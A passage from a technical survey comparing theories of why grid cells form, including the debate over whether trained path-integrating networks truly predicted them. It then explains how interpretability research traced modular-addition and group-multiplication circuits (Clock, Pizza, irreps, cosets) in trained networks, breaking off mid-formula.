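For each movement d there must be one matrix W(d) that updates the activity correctly from any starting point. The simplest example is an angle θ encoded by two units with activities cos(nθ) and sin(nθ), where n is a whole number. Turning by a further angle d rotates this pair by nd, and the rotation matrix is the same for every θ, so the pair meets this requirement. A larger population can contain several such pairs and a constant, mixed together in any way, but nothing else. The same holds for positions on a floor, with plane waves in place of waves on the circle. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of activity, so a population of N neurons must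 contain fewer than N/2 frequencies.

The limit matters because activity cannot be negative. A single cosine falls to −1. Adding a second cosine with twice the frequency and 0.35 times the height raises the lowest point to −0.71, even though the map varies more. Adding further multiples of the frequency can raise it again. A neuron therefore needs little lifting to avoid negative values if its map contains a family of related frequencies, and such a map repeats regularly.

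If every neuron had its own family, the population would soon exceed its limit. Shifted copies of one map avoid the problem, because shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. A hexagonal map made of three waves and a constant takes up seven dimensions, and so does an entire module of its shifted copies. One more neuron with a rotated lattice would add six dimensions. The constraint therefore favours neurons with the same spacing and orientation, a similarity that efficient coding alone could not explain.

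Dorrell and colleagues complete the theory with a loss that measures how easily positions could be confused:

L = ∬ exp(−|g(x) − g(x′)|² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

The exponential is close to 1 when two positions have similar activity vectors and close to 0 when the vectors are much further apart than σ. The factor χ is small for positions closer together than a length l, which the animal doesn't need to tell apart. The factor p is the probability of visiting a position, here concentrated in a region of size L. Waves much longer than L hardly vary within that region, and waves much shorter than l mostly help separate positions that the animal doesn't need to tell apart. The useful frequencies therefore lie between about 1/L and 1/l, a band that forms a ring with some thickness when plotted. A hexagonal lattice fits more related frequencies into this ring than any other lattice, and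 a hexagonal lattice of frequencies produces a hexagonal firing map. Dorrell and colleagues argue this step heuristically and checked it by simulation.

The exponential also explains why there are several modules. A simpler loss would reward only the squared distance between activity vectors. Dorrell and Whittington call such losses functionally linear, and include the principal-component and distance-preserving theories in this class. Suppose σ = 1, and one pair of vectors moves from a distance of 0.5 to 1 while another moves from 3 to 3.5. The squared distance grows by 0.75 for the close pair and by 3.25 for the distant pair, so a functionally linear loss gives more weight to separating vectors that were already easy to distinguish. The exponential loss gives about 30 times as much weight to separating the close pair as to separating the distant pair.

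A single grid module represents positions one lattice period apart identically, so the distance between their representations is zero. A linear loss can still be low if the average distance is large, but the exponential loss penalizes these pairs heavily. A second module can separate them if its spacing is not in a simple ratio to the first. Along a line, modules with spacings of 40 and 60 cm repeat together every 1.2 metres, but spacings of 40 and 57 cm repeat together only every 22.8 metres. Modules therefore allow simple frequency ratios within each module, which each neuron needs to avoid negative activity, and complicated ratios between modules, which the population needs to avoid confusing positions.

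Dorrell and Whittington computed the best non-negative codes for each combination of loss and constraint when neurons are scarce.

| | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear loss | Cells that fire in several irregular spots | Several grid modules |

Scarcity is itself an assumption. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases.

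The theory also makes predictions that were not built into it. For example, the lattices of two modules should be slightly rotated relative to each other, because modules with parallel axes would repeat together at more positions. Dorrell and colleagues calculate a best angle of about 4 degrees, within a range of 3 to 8 depending on the width of the firing spots. They report that published recordings look compatible with this, based on an analysis they call rudimentary.

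### Starting from the torus

When an animal walks one period in either of the two directions in which a grid module repeats, the module's activity vector returns to its starting value. The vectors therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is the shape made by joining the opposite edges of a sheet. Recordings from rodents published in 2022 showed that a module's activity lies on a torus.

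*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) proposes that the structure of a task determines the topology of the representation. It derives the torus in two independent ways. The first uses path integration. Movements on a plane can be combined in any order with the same result, and firing rates are bounded. A theorem about continuous groups shows that a connected, bounded set of operations that can be combined in any order must form a torus. The second uses distances. If the surface of activity vectors is flat like the floor, finite and without edges, it must be a torus or a Klein bottle. This follows from the Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which relates a surface's total curvature to its topology. The Klein bottle is ruled out because it has no consistent left and right.

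Xu, Song and colleagues tested whether the torus is enough to produce hexagons by building a network of 32 non-negative output units and forcing its activity onto a torus whose size they could set. They trained the network with a distance-preserving loss. The units' maps were hexagonal on a torus of intermediate size, diffuse on a small one and nearly square on a large one. Different placements of the torus in activity space could preserve distances about equally well yet give individual units different maps. They conclude that the torus and preserving local distances do not together guarantee hexagons, and they leave open what selects them.

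The proof that the hexagon is optimal has the same limit, because it concerns distances rather than the maps of single units. Toroidal topology is the safer prediction, because the torus persists even when a room's shape distorts the firing maps of real grid cells.

### What each theory yields

The theories differ in how many of Dorrell and Whittington's four facts they produce.

| Theory and main assumptions | Hexagonal maps | Shifted copies with one orientation | Several modules | Companion cells tuned to direction |
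|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern formation: difference-of-Gaussians targets, linear readout, no negative activity | Yes | Only with path integration added | No | No |
| Distance preservation: a chosen scale s, activity vectors of fixed length | Yes | Only with path integration added | Only if the modeller supplies them | No |
| Path-integration constraint: one matrix per movement, no negative activity, scarce neurons, nonlinear loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
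| Torus: a bounded code without edges, and either path integration or a flat metric | Only at some torus sizes | Compatible, as a torus | Not derived | No |

The last column is empty because most of these theories describe which activity should follow a movement, but not how neurons produce it. If the matrix W(d) changes with every movement, the network in effect rewires itself at each step. In hand-built path-integrating networks, the companion cells update the activity through fixed connections. A grid cell excites companions that share its lattice, and the companions tuned to the current direction excite the grid cell whose lattice is shifted that way. Dorrell and Whittington cite recordings in which the estimated connections follow this scheme.

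Trained recurrent networks with fixed connections solve the problem differently. In the cases that Dorrell and Whittington review, cells that fire in parallel bands track movement along separate directions, and the grid cells combine their signals. The networks could still integrate paths without the grid cells.

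## Did the models predict grid cells, or were the grids built in?

If training a network to integrate paths is enough to produce grid cells, the trained networks are evidence about why animals have them, and a modeller could have discovered grid cells on a computer before anyone recorded one. If the grids come from the readout target instead, we learn much less about path integration from the networks. The published claims were closer to the first view. The first highlight of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues is that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". The highlights don't mention the readout target, although the short summary beside them does mention its centre-surround shape (the peak and negative ring of a difference of Gaussians).

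### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks that learn to integrate paths also develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks, using code from the earlier papers. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output an encoding of its later positions. The researchers varied the network type, nonlinearity, learning algorithm, dropout, random seed and readout target. They couldn't try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should make grids look more common than they are.

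A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. The test for grid cells was deliberately lenient, requiring only one hidden unit with a grid score above the threshold (0.8 in the main comparison). Most networks passed the navigation test, but few passed the grid-cell test. The outcome depended mainly on the target.

| Readout target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | None |
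| Polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian bumps | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, adjusted heights | Very rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, mixed widths and several fields per cell | None |

Cueva and Wei found lattices in networks trained to output x and y coordinates, but the lattices disappeared without noise or a penalty on activity. The settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list for their sweep include neither, so their result for coordinates doesn't contradict Cueva and Wei's. Both studies found that coordinates alone don't produce grids.

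According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the papers by Sorscher's group described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. The softmax divides each Gaussian by its sum over all the place cells, which gives the narrow and broad Gaussians about the same total volume and makes the broad one much lower.

This change makes the target favour long waves over medium ones. In the earlier example, where the bumps were 10 and 20 cm wide and had equal volumes, waves of about 65 cm had the largest eigenvalue. If the bumps have equal heights instead and the narrow bump stays the same, a wave 2 metres long has an eigenvalue of about 5.4 on the same scale, while the largest eigenvalue in the medium range is only 0.09, for waves of around 46 cm. According to the theory of pattern formation, the target that the papers described should therefore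 not produce a grid of medium spacing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested intermediate cases by varying the heights of the two Gaussians. The theory gives a range of height ratios in which medium waves should dominate. No lattices appeared outside that range, as predicted, but most networks inside it scored no better than smoothed noise with the negative values removed. In a denser sweep of the range, one run out of 1,086 beat the scores of the softmax networks. Its narrow Gaussian was 3.57 times as tall as its broad one, but two runs with the same settings and different random starts scored poorly. The theory's condition therefore seems necessary for grids in these networks, but it is far from sufficient.

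When the team used a difference of softmaxes as the target and varied its width, the grid spacing rose with the width. Nearly every network had only one spacing. The theory already predicted that the target sets the spacing, so both sides could accept this result. But because the modeller chooses the spacing, it isn't a prediction about animals.

The last row of the table uses the most realistic simulated place cells. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many cells have more than one field. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each simulated cell one field plus a random number of others (three on average), with widths from 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before but formed no grids.

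### Would anyone have predicted them?

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from these results that it is "highly improbable" that such networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had known of them. Someone who had never heard of grid cells would have had little reason to choose a difference of softmaxes, which neither resembles a place cell nor improves navigation. The networks therefore fit a result that was already known, which philosophers call accommodation rather than prediction.

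The sweep can't measure that probability directly, because the share of networks with grids depends on which settings the team included. A researcher in a world without grid cells would have tried some settings far more often than others. Still, the sweep was biased towards grids, and the decisive setting was unusual, so the conclusion seems right for this family of networks.

Some theoretical work did make real predictions about grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington point out that Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed a periodic code for space before grid cells were discovered, because a repeating code lets a finite set of neurons represent an unlimited floor. Their hand-built network predicted lattices of firing spots, although the lattices were square rather than hexagonal. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise credit later hand-built networks with predicting that the relations between pairs of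 grid cells stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and that the activity of the population lies on a torus. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue more generally that many losses can have the same best solution, so a network that matches the brain doesn't show what the brain optimises. One loss can also have many solutions, so even a network trained on the right loss may reach a different solution from the brain's. They propose adding the constraints under which the brain operates. They expect these problems to affect predictions about whole populations less than predictions about single cells, since a population can encode the same variable through many different sets of firing maps.

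Supporters of the trained networks had a further argument, which was that the networks fit brain recordings well. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks accounted for activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Their method was linear regression, which fits each neuron's map as a weighted sum of the network's maps. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied maps simply give the regression more to work with. They measured variety with the participation ratio

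(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and one dominant variance gives a ratio near 1. Networks with higher ratios had better published fits. The team itself warns that this correlation is weak evidence, but it offers a way for a network to fit the recordings without sharing the brain's mechanism.

### The reply and the rejoinder

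Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, answered that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. On this view, thousands of networks without grids don't count against the theory, because they were trained on the wrong targets.

The critics' later summary attributes three further points to the reply:

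1. The critique was in effect an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning.
2. Gaussian targets can produce lattices under the right settings, and new code demonstrates it.
3. Grids from a difference of softmaxes survive changes in the width of the target.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded to all three in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They objected that modellers had picked an improbable target that yields grids and then presented the grids as a consequence of path integration. Fine-tuning, they said, was not the issue. They also argued that the theory describes the waves in the target and has nothing to do with path integration, since Sorscher's group had obtained the same grids in shallow networks that received no velocity signal.

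Schaeffer and colleagues examined the new code for Gaussian targets. It used an LSTM followed by a layer with 50% dropout, much like the network of Banino and colleagues, and it produced square lattices. The lattices disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, changed the learning rate, or changed the learning algorithm, though the network still navigated well. They then returned to the standard recurrent network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, with both ReLU and tanh. Neither activation function produced patterns more regular than filtered noise.

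The disagreement about width arose partly because the two groups tested different ranges. Sorscher's group had tested widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks of 4,096 units. The critics had tested 8 to 20 cm in networks of 1,024 units, and when they repeated the test with 4,096 units, grids again appeared at some widths but not others. Both results can be true, because grids may form within a centimetre of the best width, 12 cm, but not over most of the range of real place field widths.

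The rejoinder also included a new result against the theory itself, according to which preventing negative activity should favour hexagons over squares. When the team prevented negative activity by replacing tanh with ReLU in networks with the best-performing target, scores for hexagonal symmetry rose, but scores for square symmetry rose more, and the same networks contained both kinds of unit. The team used only three random starts for each nonlinearity, but trained the networks 20 times longer than Sorscher's group had, so hexagons probably would not have replaced the squares with more training.

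By this point the two sides agreed on much of what happens in the simulations. Sorscher's theory correctly predicts which targets cannot produce a grid and explains why the spacing follows the width, though it overstates how reliably grids appear when the target is right. None of that supports the claim that path integration causes the grids. Later modellers seem to have accepted this. *Hexagons all the way down* calls the connection between grid cells and path integration in the early networks weak, and credits distance-preserving losses with producing more uniform grids.

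### A test on recorded place cells

A narrow set of conditions would not be a problem if brains met them. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) therefore checked two of the theory's assumptions about place cells against recordings: that the population's activity has translation symmetry, and that each cell has the centre-surround shape.

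To test the first assumption, they used 320 recording sessions from an earlier experiment. For each session, they computed the table of similarities between positions and found the nearest table with perfect translation symmetry, meaning that values are constant along each diagonal. The distance between the two tables measures how far the session departs from symmetry. For comparison, they drew equally sized samples from 15,000 simulated ideal place cells. The recorded populations departed further from symmetry than the simulated ones, with p-values of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on one measure and 10⁻⁸⁷ on another.

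Those p-values are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because with 320 sessions the test can detect small departures from an ideal that no real population would meet. The test also doesn't show how large a departure the theory can tolerate. The leading eigenvectors of the recorded tables, from which the theory builds the grid, were not periodic, which is stronger evidence against the theory.

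The second assumption was harder to test because the theory's account of the target had changed. Early papers identified the target with the firing of place cells, which doesn't dip below its baseline around the place field. Later papers suggested that it might be the voltage inside a place cell when that voltage is too low to make the cell fire. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no dip in published voltage recordings from three studies either, though they judged this by eye from a selection of cells. A third suggestion was that the target is the summed input from grid cells to a place cell, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no experiment that could test this.

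### Networks without place-cell targets

In their first critique, Schaeffer and colleagues listed the properties that they thought would produce grid cells without a designed target: non-negative activity, an update rule that works the same way everywhere, a very large number of distinguishable positions, resistance to errors, and information spread evenly across cells. In 2023, the same group put a version of this list into practice in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*. "Self-supervised" means that the network is not trained to match target outputs supplied by the researchers, so nobody has to decide what a place cell looks like.

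As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, this network uses ReLU units, keeps the activity vector at a fixed length and applies a separate matrix for each movement. Its loss pushes the representations of different positions apart, preserves short distances and limits the amount of activity. The network developed several modules of aligned grid cells, which none of the networks with place-cell targets had done. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the modules to the term that separates positions, which is the exponential loss from their earlier work. This network and their earlier model are the only two they know of in which several modules emerge without being built in.

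In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) also removed the distance term. Their network receives noisy, partly masked simulated sensory input from an animal's current position and has to predict what the animal will sense next. It also receives the animal's speed and how far it has turned, but not its position or compass direction. The simulated sensory input is similar at nearby places.

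They first connected a network that develops place cells to a second network that receives movement signals, but this failed because the second network produced irregular stripes and patches. The version that worked is a single population of 2,048 units, half of which receive outside input. It obeys Dale's law, the biological rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Four fifths of the units are excitatory, and every bias is fixed at zero, so only inhibition from other units can suppress activity.

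After training, 58 units counted as grid-like with a threshold of 0.3, and 307 counted as place-like. Most of the grid-like units were in the half without outside input. Wang and colleagues then changed one feature of the model at a time. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell to 3. With learnable biases, no units counted as grid-like, although some were still place-like. Without a movement signal, both grid-like and place-like units still appeared, presumably because successive observations already show how the animal has moved.

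The evidence for place-like units is much stronger than for grid-like ones. Across ten random starts, the network averaged 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) but 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). The main network's 58 grid-like units is a high count, and some of the fall to 3 could be chance. Wang and colleagues also tested 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay, and report that the two kinds of cell coexist robustly. But they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for these tests, and 542 units in the main network pass at that level. Even at this threshold, grid-like patterns did not appear when they masked much of the input.

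The objection about designed targets does not apply to this network, because its loss does not refer to place cells. Its grids still depend on particular choices. One is Dale's law, but that is a fact about neurons, so modellers had reason to include it before they saw its effect on the grids. The network does not strengthen the case for path integration, because its grids survive without any movement signal. Like most earlier networks, it produces a single module.

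The network does make predictions that experimenters can check. It reproduces an earlier finding that a grid cell's pattern breaks up when walls turn an open arena into a zigzag of corridors. It also predicts that place cells should keep firing at the same spots in the corridors, but that experiment didn't report whether they do.

### Tuning, targets and band cells

In their review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington are lenient about tuning, because if grids appear only within a narrow range of settings, the brain could simply use those settings. They regard the target as the "more existential threat", since the theory requires a difference of Gaussians, but recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better. They write that a link between centre-surround place cells and grid cells might have been an interesting prediction, but that there is no evidence for such a link.

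eLife published Dorrell and Whittington's article with comments from three referees, one of whom objected to its leniency. In the referee's view, Sorscher's group had tried to establish what grid cells are for while also searching for the settings that produce them. A modeller who adjusts the settings until grids appear can no longer treat the grids as evidence for the proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly every theory has parameters, and that a theory that works only in a narrow range is correct, but only in that range. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description, but it doesn't answer the referee's objection about what the appearance of grids can prove.

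All three referees also thought that the article overstated the experimental evidence for path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate the claim. One referee noted that path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments, and cited a 2025 study by Redman and colleagues in which the grid cells of a real module differed slightly but consistently in orientation and spacing. The networks trained by Sorscher's group showed roughly similar variation, which counts in the networks' favour because nothing in the target requires it.

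A bigger problem for these networks is that they can integrate paths without their grid cells, as Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found. The band cells seem to integrate paths instead.

Chu and colleagues later explained how this works. The network tracks movement in two directions, using a separate ring of cells for each. A bump of activity travels around the ring as the animal moves in that direction. Each cell fires once per lap, so its activity forms evenly spaced bands on a map of the floor. The network then combines bands from the two rings into a hexagonal grid, because the target rewards waves of that length.

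The hand-built networks instead rely on grid cells and their companion cells, as the entorhinal cortex seems to. A trained network can therefore have hexagonal firing maps like an animal's and still integrate paths by a different mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington leave this discrepancy as an open problem.

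## How does a network use waves to do modular addition?

To add two numbers a and b modulo p, we add them and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The rings of band cells in the navigation networks solve a similar problem. For modular addition, researchers have traced the network's computation from the input numbers to the answer.

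*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the task's use in deep learning to Power and colleagues, who in 2022 reported a surprising effect they called grokking, in which networks answered every training example correctly early on but learned to answer unseen examples only much later. The task has only p² possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing in the input to show that 4 comes after 3, so if the numbers end up on a circle, that arrangement must result from training.

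### From circles to an answer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention step combines the vectors of different input items using weights that depend on the input, and a layer of ordinary hidden units follows. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

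The network computes the sum in three steps.

1. It turns each input number into cosines and sines at a few frequencies k. At each frequency, a becomes the pair cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p), which is a point on a circle.
2. It multiplies the waves for a by the waves for b and combines the products into waves in a + b. Writing w for 2πk/p, the cosine comes from cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar identity gives the sine.
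3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies. The answer with the highest score wins.

For example, when p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, neighboring numbers lie about 51.4 degrees apart on a circle. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine for 2. The scores of all the candidates are as follows:

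| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the best-scoring wrong one. With all three frequencies, this lead grows to 3.5, because each wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. A network that adds modulo 113 has 56 frequencies available, and a few of them can give a clear lead.

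### Checking the circuit

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. The vectors for the 113 numbers contained only six frequencies of appreciable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five. At frequency 14, the combination of hidden activity that fed the cosine was mainly

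44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are.

They then ablated (removed) parts of the computation and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were noise, at least for this task. Together, the weights and the ablations are much stronger evidence than a plot of a circle, because they show that the network uses the circle to compute its answer.

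Multiplication is the difficult step, since an ordinary layer only adds its inputs before applying a nonlinearity. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how a network without attention can do it, using hidden units that square their input. Each unit computes

[cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)]²

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. Expanding the square produces a wave in a + b, along with unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. If the unit's readout weight for answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ), the shifts cancel for the wanted wave. The unwanted waves keep their shifts, which differ from unit to unit, so they largely cancel when the network adds up many units.

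Gromov could therefore write down working weights without training a network. When he did train such networks, training produced nearly the same solution, with shifts that approximately satisfied the rule and cancelled the unwanted waves better than random shifts do. However, his paper cites a blog post that had already reverse-engineered a transformer, so he didn't make this prediction before anyone had looked inside a trained network.

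The shape of the waves depends on the nonlinearity. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that square waves, which jump between two values, describe the input weights of trained ReLU networks better than cosines do. In networks built by hand, square-wave inputs also gave higher accuracy with ReLU, while cosines were better with squaring. A theory for squaring units can therefore predict the correct frequencies but the wrong waveform for the networks people normally train.

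### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with the same circles can add in different ways. They compared two transformers that add modulo 59, one standard and one whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant value. The standard transformer used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The transformer with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

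The Pizza starts by averaging the two input points. If they lie at angles α and β on the circle, their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2. This is half the angle that the answer requires. Absolute values can double it, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The score for c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

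The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The second is the Clock's score. In the example with p = 7, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2. At frequency 1, the Clock's score for that answer is 1 for all four sums, while the Pizza's scores are 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, respectively. A second circle helps because the Pizza's score for 6 + 3 is 0.90 at frequency 2.

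Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by keeping only one circle of the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Accuracy with one circle was 32.8% overall and zero for particular differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%.

The researchers then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use both methods, with different circles used for different computations.

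Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the team's test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test was strict. It required each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component would fail even though it used waves. Still, a prediction of a simple circle, based on the task alone, would have been wrong for most of these networks.

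### From addition to other groups

Multiplication modulo a prime is a simple extension, although it first looked like a different problem because the usual Fourier analysis found nearly all frequencies in networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to putting the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper ordered the numbers by exponent, a transformer that multiplied modulo 113 showed only a few frequencies, and its hidden units fell into groups by frequency.

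In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a method for every finite group. Adding on a circle amounts to multiplying rotation matrices, and these matrices are the irreps of a ring. For another group, the network would use that group's irreps. It would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them to get the matrix for the combined move ab, and multiply that by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c is correct. For a ring, this sum is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the Clock is a special case of this method.

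The main example was S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its "standard" irrep uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its "sign" irrep only records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. These two irreps explained 84.8% of the variation in a trained network's scores. Of the network's 128 hidden units, 119 used only the standard irrep, 7 used only the sign irrep and 2 were always off. Removing the standard irrep's component for ab from the hidden activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

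Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence in networks trained on seven groups. However, networks with different random starts learned different irreps, and not always the ones with the smallest matrices. The theory therefore identified the possible components but did not predict which of them a given network would use.

### The dispute over permutations

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that the hidden units sorted rearrangements into cosets, and they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign irrep. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements that is itself a group, and combining each of its members with the same rearrangement gives a coset. For instance, the 24 rearrangements that take object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

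A unit can detect whether ab belongs to this coset. Suppose b takes object 1 to place j. Then ab takes it to place 5 only if a takes whatever is in place j to place 5. b contributes a number that encodes j to the unit's input, and a contributes the negative of the number for the place it sends to 5. These add to zero if the places match and to a positive or negative number otherwise. A ReLU unit responds only to positive sums, so a second unit with reversed signs detects the negative ones. Repeating the test for all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the rearrangement.

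In 228 networks trained on five or six objects, more than 99% of the hidden units had values that clustered by coset. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value in trained networks. Under their account, this should help because it lets one unit detect both kinds of mismatch. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix account does not predict.

A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching places would produce the same scores, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two methods. For the standard irrep, the sum of the diagonal entries equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. This sum is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any wrong answer.

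In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that each side had described part of the same structure. They found that the units were built from small sets of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. For S5 and the standard irrep, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on two other groups, the vectors formed a tetrahedron and an icosahedron. A function built from such a set belongs to a single irrep and is constant on cosets, which explains both earlier observations.

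Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn the standard irrep of S5 much more often than the other irrep with 4 × 4 matrices. The new account explains this by the number of units each irrep needs. The standard irrep's smallest set has 5 vectors, and a complete circuit needs one unit for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 units. The other irrep needs at least 10 vectors and therefore at least 100 units.

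Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than trying every input. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but nothing for about half, and they claim to understand only roughly half of the networks. The program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, although they caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results again seemed to support that account. The success of those interventions is therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it first seemed.

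### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) claims that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves remainder 2 after division by 3 and remainder 4 after division by 5. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

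A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors except 1, but waves can still pick out "approximate cosets". In the table for 5 + 4, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1; 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Only 2, the correct answer, appears in all three sets.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that if a network's frequencies are random, a sufficient number of them grows with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than 0.4. Making p ten times larger adds about two frequencies. The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention also grew logarithmically with p.

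Networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors are an exception and use every frequency. This agrees with a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026). They proved that a network whose hidden units square their inputs must use every frequency if it gives the right answer the largest possible lead over the other answers.

The proofs by McCracken and colleagues assume that the hidden units have already become waves, so they explain how waves can solve the task but not why training produces them. Their algorithm is also general enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza, even though the two circuits arrange input pairs differently. At each frequency, the Clock puts all pairs with the same sum at one point on a circle, while the Pizza spreads them along a line through the circle's centre.

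## Can the waves be derived from the training process?

A network could in principle add by memorising all p² answers, so the fact that waves can solve modular addition doesn't show that training has to find them. To show that, one has to follow the weights through gradient descent and work out where they go. Most attempts concern the kind of network that Gromov solved by hand, in which each hidden unit squares its input. For the question a + b, a unit contributes

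w[c] (u[a] + v[b])²

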